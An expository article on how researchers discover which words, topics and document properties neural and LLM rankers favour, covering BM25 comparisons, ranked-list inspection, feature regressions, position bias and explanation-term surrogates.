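# Methods for discovering what content neural rankers prefer

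## What a neural ranker does and what it means for it to prefer some content

A search engine answers a query with a list of documents, the most promising first. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have increasingly used neural rankers to order that list. A neural ranker is a trained neural network that orders documents for a query, usually by giving each one a relevance score and sorting by score. Neural rankers are used in web search, in specialised search in fields such as law and medicine, and in systems that fetch text for a chatbot to answer from. The designers choose the network and the training data, but nobody specifies which words or topics should count in a document's favour. To learn which ones do, researchers have to study the trained model's behaviour or its internals.

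Older systems were easier to read. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval*, describe old and new rankers with one formula:

$$f(s,t) = g(\psi(s), \phi(t), \eta(s,t))$$

Here, s is the query and t is the document. The functions ψ and φ extract features from each text alone, η extracts features from the two together, and g turns all of these into a score. Before neural rankers, engineers defined the features by hand, such as how often the query words occur in the title or how many links point to the page, and training determined only g. In a neural ranker, training usually determines all four functions, so there is no list of features to consult.

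### From a query to a ranked list

Running a large network over every document in a collection would take too long, so search systems usually work in two steps. A fast method fetches some candidate documents, and the ranker reorders them. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes an early system of this kind. BM25, a classical word-matching formula, fetches about a thousand passages. BERT, a language model from 2018, then reads the query with one passage at a time and outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. The system sorts the passages by that probability. The paper evaluates the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries and ignoring anything below tenth place. On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25 alone scored 16.7, and reranking with the larger BERT model scored 36.5.

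The first step limits what we can learn from the final list. If BM25 supplied the candidates, every candidate shares at least one word with the query, so we cannot tell from the list how the ranker would score a document that shares none.

BERT in this role is a cross-encoder, which takes the query and document together and outputs one score. Any query word can interact with any document word, so the effect of a document word may depend on the whole query. A dense retriever encodes the query and document as separate vectors and uses their similarity as the score, commonly the dot product, as *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) describes. Because the document vectors do not depend on the query, engineers can compute them in advance. This makes dense retrievers fast enough for the first step too, and *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question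 Answering* (2020) found that one could outperform word matching there.

LLM rerankers, large language models prompted or trained to order candidate documents, vary more in what they put out. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes the main designs:

- Pointwise: the prompt asks whether one document is relevant, and the probability of the answer "Yes" can serve as its score.
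- Pairwise: the prompt holds two documents and the model returns the identifier of the more relevant one. A sorting algorithm can build the list from many such comparisons. Setwise rerankers do the same with more than two documents per call.
- Listwise: the prompt holds a group of documents and the model returns their identifiers in order.

Preferences are hardest to study in listwise rankers. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) used the listwise design with GPT-4, partly because the scoring methods of the time needed output probabilities that GPT-4 did not make available. A hundred passages were too many for one prompt, so GPT-4 ordered the bottom twenty, then the window moved up ten places, and this was repeated until it reached the top. This procedure never gives a passage a score. A passage's place depends on which other passages share its window, and the paper also warns that the output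 of large language models can be unstable. An experimenter can therefore only measure how many places a document moves, preferably over several runs.

Every ranked list contains preference pairs, which are pairs of documents where the ranker places one above the other for the same query. A list of M documents contains M(M−1)/2 of them, so twenty passages give 190. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* trained a small cross-encoder to reproduce the pairs from ChatGPT's orderings for 10,000 queries. The cross-encoder gives scores, but it only imitates ChatGPT, so a preference found in it still needs to be checked against ChatGPT itself.

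Three test collections recur in this research. MS MARCO holds about a million queries from real search engine users, with an average of one passage per query that human annotators marked as relevant. The Deep Learning Track at TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations, began in 2019 and uses far fewer queries (43 that year and 54 in 2020). ClueWeb09 is a large crawl of web pages from 2009.

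### BM25 as a yardstick

BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with a weight for each word's rarity and a correction for the document's length. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

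The sum runs over the words t that occur in both the query q and the document d. N is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) is the number of those that contain t, so the logarithm is large for rare words. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2 and a word found in 100,000 gets 2.2 (with natural logarithms). The second factor depends on tf(t,d), the number of times t occurs in the document, and on the document's length l_d compared with the average length L. The constants k₁ and b are free, and k₁ = 1.2 with b = 0.75 is a common choice.

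With those values and a document of average length, one occurrence of a query word multiplies the rarity weight by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4 and ten by just under 2. The multiplier never reaches 2.2, so repeating a query word soon adds little to a page's score.

BM25's content preferences can thus be read from its formula. It rewards query words, especially rare ones. Adding a word that is not in the query contributes nothing and normally lowers the score very slightly, because it makes the document longer. In the survey's example, a page that mentions only "star-crossed lovers" scores nothing for the query "tragic love story". Neural rankers can match the two phrases by meaning, which is a large part of their appeal, but this also means that words outside the query, of which there are a great many, can raise a document's score.

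Researchers compare neural rankers with BM25 because BM25 scores documents using counts of query words. Where a neural ranker orders documents differently, it must be using something other than those counts. Researchers can also add words to the query until BM25 reproduces the neural ranker's order. Fidelity is how closely the two orders agree.

### Four claims in one phrase

A content preference is a ranker's tendency to score documents higher because they contain certain words or topics or have certain properties, other things being equal. People shorten this to "the ranker prefers X", which can stand for at least four different claims.

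The weakest is an association: documents with X tend to rank high. Ranked lists are enough to establish it.

A stronger claim is about effect: adding X to a document raises its score when the rest of the text stays the same, or f(q, d+X) > f(q, d). Testing this requires changing documents and running the ranker again.

A claim about mechanism is a claim that some pattern in the network's internal activations represents X and that the score depends on that pattern. Both parts need evidence, because the activations can contain information about a property without that information affecting the score.

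The universal claim is that the ranker favours X for every query, whether or not the documents containing X are relevant. A spammer could paste a word with this property into any page to raise its ranking.

An example with made-up texts and scores shows how much association and effect can differ. The query is "remove red wine from carpet", and the word under study is "household".

| Document (invented) | Has "household"? | Score | Score after deleting or adding the word |
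|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Blot the wine, pour cold water on the carpet and cover it with salt. More household tips inside." | yes | 8.2 | 8.2 (deleted) |
| B. "Household stains: dab red wine with vinegar and washing-up liquid." | yes | 7.6 | 7.6 (deleted) |
| C. "How carpet makers dye wool a deep wine red." | no | 3.1 | 3.1 (added) |
| D. "Which red wine goes with lamb?" | no | 1.4 | 1.4 (added) |

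The two documents with "household" average 7.9 and the two without it 2.25. Going by the list alone, one would report a strong preference for the word. But deleting it from A and B costs them nothing, and adding it to C and D gains them nothing. People who write cleaning advice happen to use the word, and cleaning advice is what the query asks for. Something else in A and B earns the score, perhaps the instructions to blot and dab. (A real network would hardly return exactly the same score after an edit. The question in practice is whether the change is larger than the one an unimportant word would cause.)

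The network very likely still represents "household" internally, since the word is part of its input, but in the example that representation doesn't affect the score for this query.

Conversely, some words move scores strongly although hardly any high-ranking document contains them. Lyu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, charts words that an attack program chose for 40 ClueWeb09 queries. The program added up to five words or word fragments to the start of a document to shift its rank under a BERT cross-encoder. The queries range from "keyboard reviews" to "lymphoma in dogs", yet the program chose "acceptable" for 19 of them, a word that no one would have identified by reading ranked lists.

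The chart is evidence that a few words unrelated to the query can move a document a long way, and that some of these words recur. It doesn't establish a universal preference, because the program chose words separately for each query, and the chart doesn't show what "acceptable" would do for the other 21 queries. The direction of the movement is also unclear. Lyu's text describes lifting documents from the bottom ten of a hundred into the top ten, while the caption describes demoting the highest-ranked document.

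Claims about the effect of content are hard to test even with full control over the documents. Adding a word also makes the document longer, so a fair test compares it with a neutral word of similar length. The word's position matters too. Nogueira and Cho cut off each passage so that the query and passage together fit into 512 tokens (words or word fragments), and a word added beyond the cut cannot affect the score. A document's score can change without changing its rank, and its rank can change while its score stays the same. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example list for the query "can you do yoga from a chair" in which the top five scores run from 9.37 down to 9.29. A gain of 0.1 would move the fifth document to first place, but in a list with wide gaps the same gain would leave the order unchanged.

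In a dense retriever, adding a word to a document shifts the document's vector by some amount Δ, which is the same whatever the query. If the retriever scores with a dot product, the score for a query changes by the dot product of the query's vector with Δ. The word therefore raises that document's score for every query only if Δ points at least roughly the same way as all the query vectors. This is possible if the query vectors lie close together in one region of the space, and much harder if they spread out in all directions. The same analysis doesn't apply to cross-encoders, because there the query can alter how the network processes the added word.

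### Preferences that follow relevance and preferences that do not

Most of a good ranker's preferences are harmless. It should, for example, score pages about stains higher for a query about stains. Others are spurious, meaning that the ranker rewards something that correlated with relevance in the training data but does not make a document more useful. Anand and colleagues describe models that learn such shortcuts as right for the wrong reasons.

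Training data leave plenty of room for a ranker to learn preferences for things other than relevance. MS MARCO's annotators worked from the top ten Bing results, and the average query has one passage marked relevant. *Brown University at TREC Deep Learning 2019* (2020) describes the usual way to get negative examples, which is to treat any other pairing of query and passage as unrelated. Some of those passages surely answer the query but were not marked. A network trained on such data learns to tell marked passages from unmarked ones, and any feature that helps with that can affect the score. Such features could include whether the passage answers the query, but also a tidy encyclopedic style if marked passages happen to have it more often.

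To decide which preferences are spurious, someone has to judge relevance independently of the model, and Guo and colleagues call relevance in this kind of search vague in definition and highly dependent on the user. In the yoga list, a buying guide for "yoga ball chairs" ranks fourth, with the same score as a page on seated twists. It seems to match the words "yoga" and "chair" without addressing the question, though a searcher about to buy a chair might find it relevant. A preference is most clearly spurious when the added content could not help any searcher, as with "acceptable" at the start of a page about dogs with lymphoma.

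### One query or all of them

A local claim concerns one query, or one document under one query. Lyu lists three local questions: why the ranker treats a document as relevant, why it places one document above another, and why it orders the whole list as it does. Researchers call the answers pointwise, pairwise and listwise explanations, respectively. The same words also describe designs of LLM rerankers, but the two uses are independent, so one can ask a pairwise question about a pointwise ranker.

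Global claims are about the model as a whole. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) write in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* that a global explanation should hold for all or most of a model's inputs and outputs. Their example, which doesn't refer to any particular query, is that an older statistical ranking method tends to favour short documents more under one way of smoothing its word probabilities than under another.

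A global claim need not be universal in the sense above. BM25 rewards rare query words whatever the query, so that rule is global, but no single word is rewarded for all queries because a word counts only if it is in the query. The master-key claim is much more specific than the claim that the model behaves consistently, and evidence for consistent behaviour does not support it.

Generalizing from local to global preferences takes many varied queries. The 43 queries of the 2019 Deep Learning Track can show that a pattern is common, but they are too few to rule out a class of queries where it reverses.

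### What an investigator can get at

How much of this an investigator can test depends on their access to the model. Anand and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In the strongly agnostic setting, the investigator sees only the order of the documents. In the weakly agnostic setting, they also see the scores. In the white-box setting, they have the model's parameters and all its intermediate activations. Most of the black-box methods in the survey assume that scores are available, so they may not apply to a commercial service that returns only a ranked list.

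With only the order of the results, a researcher can establish associations and can test effects crudely, by editing a document and checking whether its rank changes. This test misses any edit that raises the score without moving the document past its neighbour. Scores remove that problem and make it possible to give each word an attribution, a number for its share in the score. Claims about mechanism need the ranker's parameters, because behaviour alone cannot show which internal pattern produced it. Anyone who can submit enough edited documents under enough queries can in principle test the universal claim, but with only the order, the number of trials needed gets large very quickly.

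Even with access to every parameter of an open listwise LLM reranker, an investigator may find no relevance score for an individual document, because the model outputs a string of document identifiers. The investigator can read the probability that the model picks each identifier, but that probability is for a place in a particular list and depends on the other documents in it.

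## Reading and comparing ranked lists

The most direct way to look for content preferences is to read a ranker's top results. The investigator chooses some queries, reads the first ten or so results for each, notes what the documents have in common and which look wrong, and counts how often each observation recurs. Comparing two rankers' lists for the same query also helps. Both lists will be about the query's topic, so the investigator can concentrate on the documents that only one ranker places high.

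*DiffIR* (Jose, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that takes the result files of two rankers and picks out the queries on which they differ most. If relevance judgments exist, the tool scores both rankers on every query and selects the queries with the largest gap. Otherwise it can use a rank correlation that gives more weight to disagreements near the top of the list. The correlation also detects differences that the scores miss, since two rankers can earn the same score with entirely different documents. For each selected query, the tool shows both lists, with every document's position in the other list. If the user supplies the model's word or passage weights, it also shows the part of each document that mattered most to the score.

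In their case study, Jose and colleagues compared several rankers on the TREC Robust 2004 benchmark, including EPIC and BERT–MaxP. EPIC weights individual words by importance, including related words that the document doesn't contain. BERT–MaxP splits a document into passages and uses the score of the best one. For the query "new fuel sources", EPIC gave high scores to words such as "ethanol" and "coal" but didn't distinguish new fuels from old ones, while BERT–MaxP did. For "agoraphobia", assessors had not judged half of BERT–MaxP's top ten documents. The highlighted passages suggested that none of these were relevant, yet they ranked far above documents containing that word.

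Jose and colleagues suggest that BERT–MaxP may have a problem with rare words, and they recommend a quantitative test of whether the behaviour is systematic. I think producing hypotheses like this is the right use of manual inspection. BERT–MaxP beat BM25 on the benchmark as a whole (0.324 against 0.253 in mean average precision, a common measure of ranking quality), so the averages gave no reason to suspect trouble with rare words. But a single query can't establish the cause, which could be the rarity of the word, the query being one word long, or the documents that happened to be available. A test would need many queries of each kind, and a count of how often documents without the query word outrank relevant ones that contain it.

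### Labelling errors and counting them

To count patterns in ranked lists, researchers need labels that another person could apply. *QUEST* (2023), a dataset of queries that ask for sets of entities, came with an error analysis of 1,145 query-document pairs. The annotators looked at relevant documents that the first search step had missed, irrelevant documents that it had ranked above relevant ones, and mistakes by the classifier that processed the top hundred. For each pair, they recorded whether the document was relevant, which parts of the query it satisfied, and whether its text contained enough evidence to decide. They also checked the truncated text that the model had received. A document may rank low because truncation removed the evidence, rather than because the ranker disfavours its content.

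Some rankings scored as errors are valid. In a question-answering system for company documents, *Reference-Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering over Heterogeneous Proprietary Documents* (2025) attributes 23.3% of failures to the first search step and 76.7% to the reranker choosing the wrong passage. Human evaluators read 100 sampled cases of each type and found that the reranker had often chosen a valid answer other than the one marked as correct. Someone who relied on those marks alone could mistake valid choices for evidence of a spurious preference.

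A sample of 100 cases gives a percentage to within about ten points either way, which is enough to spot a common type of error but not to compare two similar rankers. A sample made up only of errors also can't show what content a ranker prefers. If 40% of the wrongly promoted documents contain a bulleted list, we can't infer a preference for lists without also counting lists among the correctly promoted documents and those that stayed low.

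### Other explanations for a pattern

A pattern in the top results may come from the candidate documents rather than the ranker. Suppose that seven of the top ten results for medical queries come from hospital websites. If hospital websites also supply 70 of the 100 candidates, the ranker has shown no preference for them, but if they supply only 20, their overrepresentation needs explaining. Anyone inspecting a ranking therefore has to compare the top results with the full set of candidates, but many people skip this step because candidates below the first page are tedious to read.

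Relevant documents also tend to share vocabulary, both with one another and with the query. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, studied this with six rerankers and three datasets. For each query they computed

$$D = \max_{p\ \text{relevant}} \mathrm{BM25}(q,p) \;-\; \max_{p\ \text{irrelevant}} \mathrm{BM25}(q,p)$$

If D is negative, some irrelevant passage matches the query's words better than every relevant passage does. The rerankers were generally good at finding relevant passages that resembled the query, but tended to make mistakes when D was low.

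On DRUID, a dataset of claims and web evidence for fact-checking, the top choices of all six rerankers agreed more with BM25's scores than with the human labels, by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages, all six agreed more with the labels.

Missing context may partly explain why the rerankers seem to prefer passages that repeat the query. When Hagström and colleagues read samples with low D, they found many relevant passages that made little sense without the rest of the page. Adding the page title to each passage raised the share of correct top choices on Natural Questions from 0.65 to 0.77 for Cohere's commercial reranker. This gain may come from the added context, but a title can also add query words, and BM25 itself improved from 0.46 to 0.50. Adapting the prompt to fact-checking raised GPT-4o's result on DRUID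 from 0.73 to 0.83, and the model then agreed slightly better with the labels than with BM25, so at least part of its apparent preference for query words depended on the prompt.

D is still useful for separating relevance from shared vocabulary. When D is high, a ranker that uses the question's meaning and one that counts shared words will both put a relevant passage first. When D is negative, their rankings should differ, so those are the queries worth reading.

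The last problem is that the inspector picks the examples. In their survey, Anand and colleagues criticize a surprising number of papers for claiming interpretability on the basis of simple anecdotal experiments, in which people look at example explanations and typically judge each one good or bad. A tool like DiffIR doesn't solve this problem because it selects the most extreme disagreements, which is an efficient way to find hypotheses but can't show how common a pattern is. To estimate that, the investigator should draw queries at random before reading any results. It also helps to hide which ranker produced which list, as Jose and colleagues report that an earlier comparison tool by Thomas and Hawking did.

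### Giving every ranker the same documents

*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) addresses the candidate problem by removing the first search step from the experiment. The experiment used 345 groups of eight articles from Multi-News, a collection in which professional editors grouped news articles by story and summarized each group. The first sentence of each summary served as the query, and every ranker received the first 600 characters of each of the eight articles in that group.

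Three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-mini) ranked the articles with instructions to consider only relevance. Arat and Sefer compared their rankings with random order and with two rankers whose rules are known, BM25 and maximal marginal relevance (MMR). MMR starts from BM25's scores and penalises articles that repeat what it has already selected. Lists similar to BM25's would suggest that a language model was mostly matching words, while lists similar to MMR's might mean it was favouring variety.

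Kendall's τ measures how closely two ranked lists agree. It is the share of document pairs that the lists put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 expected by chance.

| | τ with BM25 | Same order as BM25 (share of pairs) | Query words covered by the top three, compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.19 | 60% | 9 points fewer |
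| Qwen | 0.33 | 67% | 6 points fewer |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 71% | 5 points fewer |

All three models' selections covered more of the query's words than a random selection did, by 6 to 10 points, but none reproduced BM25's order. The models agreed with MMR about as much as with BM25, and they differed in how much repetition they allowed. With five articles selected, Llama's choices overlapped with one another slightly less than BM25's did, while GPT-5-mini's overlapped more than BM25's or MMR's.

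The coverage gap is less informative than it looks because coverage counts query words. This favors BM25, which scores articles by their query words, and MMR, which starts from BM25. The agreement figures are better evidence because every ranker chose from the same eight articles, so differences in retrieval can't explain why the lists differ.

Arat and Sefer also ran a more conventional comparison on 123 TREC Deep Learning queries with 100 passages each. A small cross-encoder and GPT-5.4-mini both did well: 69% and 74% of their top three passages were relevant. Yet their top threes had an average overlap of only 0.231, measured as shared passages divided by all distinct passages in the two sets. One shared passage would give 0.2. Two rankers can thus be about equally good and still pick mostly different documents, and a benchmark score doesn't reveal what distinguishes their choices. (Each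 query had at least five highly relevant passages, so there was room for both to be right.)

A fixed pool makes the comparison between rankers fair, but its articles still differ in many ways at once. We therefore can't tell which properties Llama favored just from knowing that it orders 40% of pairs differently from BM25.

### Regressing rank on document features

Measuring many properties of documents and fitting a statistical model can show which properties go with a high rank. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of a simulation in which website authors keep rewriting their pages to raise their rank with an LLM ranker. The ranker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked five to ten documents per query for 20 queries in each of six domains (retail, video games, books, web, news and debate).

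For each query the ranker saw the documents in five shuffled orders, and the experimenters averaged the resulting ranks:

$$\bar{R}(d,q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} r_k(d,q)$$

They labelled the top 10% of documents as winners and described every document by 25 features. Eight concern structure (length, headings, bullet points), eight concern evidence (citations, statistics, quotations) and nine concern language and meaning (similarity to the query, variety of vocabulary). A logistic regression then estimated the probability of winning:

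$$P(\text{winner}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k z_k)}}$$

Here z_k is feature k, rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1, and w_k is its coefficient. Raising feature k by one standard deviation while holding the other 24 constant multiplies the predicted odds of winning by e^{w_k}, so a coefficient of 0.7 would about double them.

Before any rewriting, the regression separated winners from the rest fairly well. Depending on the domain, it had a 0.81 to 0.93 chance of giving a random winner a higher probability than a random non-winner. The three strongest features included the ratio of distinct words to total words in five of the six domains, similarity to the query in three, and length in two.

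I would be careful with this ranking of features. Each domain supplied only 100 to 200 documents, so about 10 to 20 winners, which is very little data for estimating 25 coefficients. The definition of the separation measure doesn't mention held-out documents, so some of the success may be overfitting. Several features are also correlated. Long texts repeat words, which lowers the ratio of distinct words, so the regression may split the credit between length and vocabulary differently in another sample. When Gao and colleagues changed the cutoff for winners from 5% to 10% or from 10% to 20%, the selected features overlapped by about 40%. For sets of five, this means that about three features were selected at both cutoffs, compared with one expected by chance.

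In each round of the simulation, another language model rewrote a random share of the losing documents (29% on average) to bring them closer to the winners on the five strongest features. The ranker then ranked the new collection, and the experimenters refitted the regression. After 20 rounds, variety of vocabulary was a leading feature in one domain, down from five, and the number of paragraphs was a leading feature in three, up from none. The documents had changed but the ranker had not, so these coefficients describe a ranker together with a collection, and we can't treat them as fixed preferences that hold for other documents.

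Gao and colleagues warn against interpreting their results causally. Some features that measure evidence, such as citations, had negative coefficients in some domains, but the researchers stress that this doesn't mean a citation lowers a document's rank. Documents with many citations might, for instance, be drier or less direct in ways that the 25 features don't capture.

*NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at ACL, applied 26 classical features to one neural ranker, ColBERT. ColBERT is related to dense retrievers but keeps a vector for every token of a text instead of one for the whole text. The features include BM25 scores, measures of word rarity, the positions of query words and document length. The category counts in the paper add up to 29, so the exact list is uncertain. The data were 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each.

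The features accounted for 28% of the variance in ColBERT's scores. A model trained to predict the order instead reached an NDCG@5 of 0.99, and the paper concludes that ColBERT's ordering on this dataset is largely recoverable from classical signals. NDCG@5 measures how high a list places valuable passages in its first five positions, relative to the best possible order, so 1 is perfect. But Kendall's τ between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.38, which means that about three pairs in ten were in the wrong order.

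The two figures are hard to reconcile without knowing how the paper assigned value to the passages. If only ColBERT's top passage counted, 0.99 would mean that the features nearly always find it. Getting the top passage right and ordering the other four at random would give an average τ of 0.4, close to the reported value. If ColBERT's scores themselves served as the values, 0.99 would mean much less. Five passages with scores of 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 would earn about 0.97 on average in random order, because swapping passages with such similar scores barely lowers NDCG. Sukherman and colleagues give 0.59 as the result of random ordering, but that assumes one relevant passage per query. They acknowledge that with five passages, NDCG@5 covers the entire list and may look better than it would with a hundred.

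The 28% also needs careful interpretation. The strongest features in the model of scores were the length of the query and the average rarity of its words. Both are the same for all five passages, so they can't affect which one ranks first. They help predict whether ColBERT's scores for a query will be high or low overall, which has no bearing on content preferences. Anyone regressing scores on features should first subtract each query's average score, or predict the order within queries instead, where BM25 and similar matching features mattered more.

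### Averaging over input order

A cross-encoder scores each document separately, so the procedures above can be applied directly to its ranked lists. The output of a listwise LLM reranker also depends on the order of the candidates in the prompt. If the candidates are in BM25 order and the model favours early positions, the documents it ranks highest will contain many query words even if the model doesn't use those words to rank them. Someone examining the lists would then mistake an effect of position for a content preference.

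Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, measured how large the effect can be. They gave three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters the same candidates in 20 different orders. The task was recommending films and books, so the figures may not carry over exactly to search. They read the rankings from the models' output probabilities, which removes any randomness from text generation. Even so, the average τ between two rankings of the same 25 candidates was between 0.58 and 0.70. This means that reshuffling the prompt reversed, on average, 45 to 63 of the 300 candidate pairs.

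They also measured how much the preference between two given candidates depends on where each one appears in the prompt, for example near the start or near the end. The probability that one beat the other differed by 0.39 to 0.54 between the most and least favourable placements. This probably overstates the effect. Dividing the prompt into three regions gives nine combinations of placements, so each estimate rests on only about two of the 20 orders. The gap between the largest and smallest of nine such rough estimates will be wide even if placement matters little.

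The direction of the position effect varies, so one cannot correct for it by assuming that early documents always benefit. In the recommendation experiments, Bito and colleagues found that the smallest model put early candidates in its top five less often than later ones. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found the opposite in passage search. They placed a relevant passage at each of 20 positions in turn, and existing rerankers did worse when it came late.

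Qiao and colleagues propose two causes of position bias in rerankers. The architecture of language models tends to favour early tokens, and relevant passages usually stand near the top of the training lists, so a model can learn to rely on position. Their results support the second cause. A reranker they trained without varying the order of the training lists had an average NDCG@10 (out of 100) over ten datasets of 50.2 with candidates in the retriever's order and 40.3 with shuffled candidates. RankZephyr, an open reranker trained partly on shuffled lists, fell only from 51.1 to 49.8. A version they trained with every passage appearing evenly across positions, and with a correction for the remaining imbalance, fell from 52.4 to 52.0.

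A small drop in such a score doesn't guarantee stable lists, because different documents can earn the same score. One of the correction methods that Bito and colleagues tested had the best hit rate (how often a relevant item reached the top five) in every setting. In the setting where they plotted results by prompt position, the method also gave items from all positions a similar chance of reaching the top. Yet the τ between its rankings for different input orders was at most 0.13, so most of what one would read in any single list was due to the random input order.

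Averaging ranks over several random orders tends to cancel the effects of position, since each document appears in both good and bad positions, while any effect of content remains. When Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled runs into one ranking, the τ between such combined rankings rose to between 0.72 and 0.80, so three runs help but don't settle the order of every pair. Qiao and colleagues tested a similar method on two TREC query sets and found that ranking quality peaked after six to eight orders for an ordinary reranker and after four to six for their corrected one. With so few runs, rotating the list systematically is better than shuffling it, since five random shuffles can easily put one document near the front four times.

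The fixed-pool results also contain position effects, because Arat and Sefer shuffled the eight articles only once per story. They gave all three models the same order, which keeps the comparison between models fair. Llama's τ of 0.19 with BM25 could reflect either a different preference or the particular shuffle. Comparing Llama's own rankings across input orders would separate the two explanations. In CHASE's debate domain, two rankings of the same documents by the same model had an average τ of only 0.49. Self-agreement that low limits how closely a ranker's individual lists can match those of any other ranker.

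## Explanation terms that let a simple ranker copy a complex one

A regression on document features can only attribute a ranking to properties that someone chose to measure. Finding out whether a ranker favours pages about music or pages about war requires a method that can return any word. An explanation term is a word added to the query so that a simple, transparent ranker reproduces the neural ranker's order. Suppose a word-counting ranker with the query "keyboard review music" returns nearly the same list as a neural ranker with the query "keyboard review". One might then guess that the neural ranker treats the query as one about musical instruments.

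Singh and Anand developed this approach in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (2018) and published it in 2020 under the name intent modelling. Their simple ranker is a surrogate, a model that imitates another and that people examine instead. It imitates the ranked list for one query, whereas LIME, a popular surrogate method, usually explains a single document's score.

### From a ranked list to a few words

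The method takes its words from the documents retrieved for the query. Singh and Anand score each word by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are common in these documents but rare elsewhere, and keep the best 1,000 as candidates. They then build a matrix with a row for each candidate word and a column for each preference pair. If the neural ranker places document $d_i$ above $d_j$, the entry for word w is

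$$P_{w,(i,j)} = S(w,d_i) - S(w,d_j)$$

Here, S is the score that the simple ranker gives a document when w is the whole query. In the experiments, S was the number of times w occurs in the document divided by the document's length. A positive entry means that S is higher for the document that the neural ranker ranks higher.

A set of words T covers a pair if the entries of its words in that column add up to more than zero. The preference coverage of T is the number of pairs it covers:

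$$C(T) = \#\Big\{(i,j) : \sum_{w \in T} P_{w,(i,j)} > 0\Big\}$$

The simple ranker adds up the scores of its query words, so with T as its query, it orders the covered pairs, and only those, as the neural ranker does.

The share of pairs covered, s, is one measure of fidelity. Singh and Anand instead use Kendall's τ, which equals 2s − 1 when there are no ties. A τ of 0.5 then means that 75% of the pairs agree.

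*Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* (Lyu and Anand, 2023) illustrates fidelity with three documents. For the query "keyboard review", a neural ranker returns the order d1, d2, d3, while a word-counting ranker returns d2, d3, d1. The two rankers agree on the order of only one of the three pairs (d2 above d3), so the word-counting ranker's fidelity is 1/3. When "music" is added to its query, the word-counting ranker returns d1, d3, d2, which matches the neural ranker on two pairs and raises the fidelity to 2/3.

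The word counts below are invented to produce these lists. I have added a fourth word, "delivery", to show a weakness of the method.

| Word | Per 100 words in d1, d2, d3 | d1 above d2 | d1 above d3 | d2 above d3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 2, 3, 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| review | 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| music | 6, 0, 2 | +6 | +4 | −2 |
| delivery | 4, 1, 0 | +3 | +4 | +1 |

For the three pairs, the two query words alone give sums of −2, −1 and +1, so they cover one pair. Adding "music" changes the sums to +4, +3 and −1, which covers two pairs. Adding "delivery" instead gives +1, +3 and +2, which covers all three. By fidelity, "delivery" is the better explanation, even if the word has no effect on the neural ranker and d1 just happens to be a page from an online shop.

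Finding the best set of words is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. Singh and Anand therefore choose words greedily, adding the word that increases coverage most at each step, up to ten words. This can miss the best set because words interact. In their example for the query "health hazards", "medicine" alone covers three pairs, and adding "handle" lowers the coverage to two.

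If the neural ranker's scores are available, Singh and Anand filter the candidate words before building the matrix. In a sample of documents, they replace each candidate with a word outside the ranker's vocabulary, which keeps the document length constant. They keep the 500 words whose replacement lowers the score most. They then add each of these words to documents that lack it, and keep the 250 that raise the score most. Preference coverage depends only on where the words occur, so the filter adds a measure of each word's effect on the neural ranker.

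### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of the words a neural ranker relies on, so Singh and Anand tested their method on simpler rankers whose words they knew. One of these, RM3-10, takes ten characteristic words from the top ten documents of a first search and uses them to rerank the results with a word-counting formula. The method received RM3-10's ranked lists for 300 ClueWeb09 queries and had to recover the ten words for each query. The surrogate used a somewhat different formula from RM3-10, so it couldn't copy RM3-10 perfectly even with the right words.

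The results depended heavily on which preference pairs went into the matrix. Below, local fidelity is τ for the top ten documents, and global fidelity is τ for the top thousand.

| Preference pairs used | Right words | Local fidelity | Global fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs from the top ten | 13% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Random pairs from the whole list | 33% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Random pairs, weighted towards high ranks | 36% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
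| Top ten plus random pairs | 58% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Top ten plus pairs of a high-ranked and a random document | 56% | 0.53 | 0.77 |

With pairs from the top ten only, the surrogate copied the top ten almost perfectly using mostly wrong words. For the query "atypical squamous cells", RM3-10's words were "atypical", "tumor", "lesion", "cell", "genotype", "spindle" and "fibroblast". The method returned "medicine", "fibroblast", "positive", "cytoplasm", "clear", "different" and "damage", and only "fibroblast" is among RM3-10's words. With random pairs added, it returned "atypical", "cell", "spindle", "genotype", "diethylstilbestrol" and "medicine", and the first four are among RM3-10's words.

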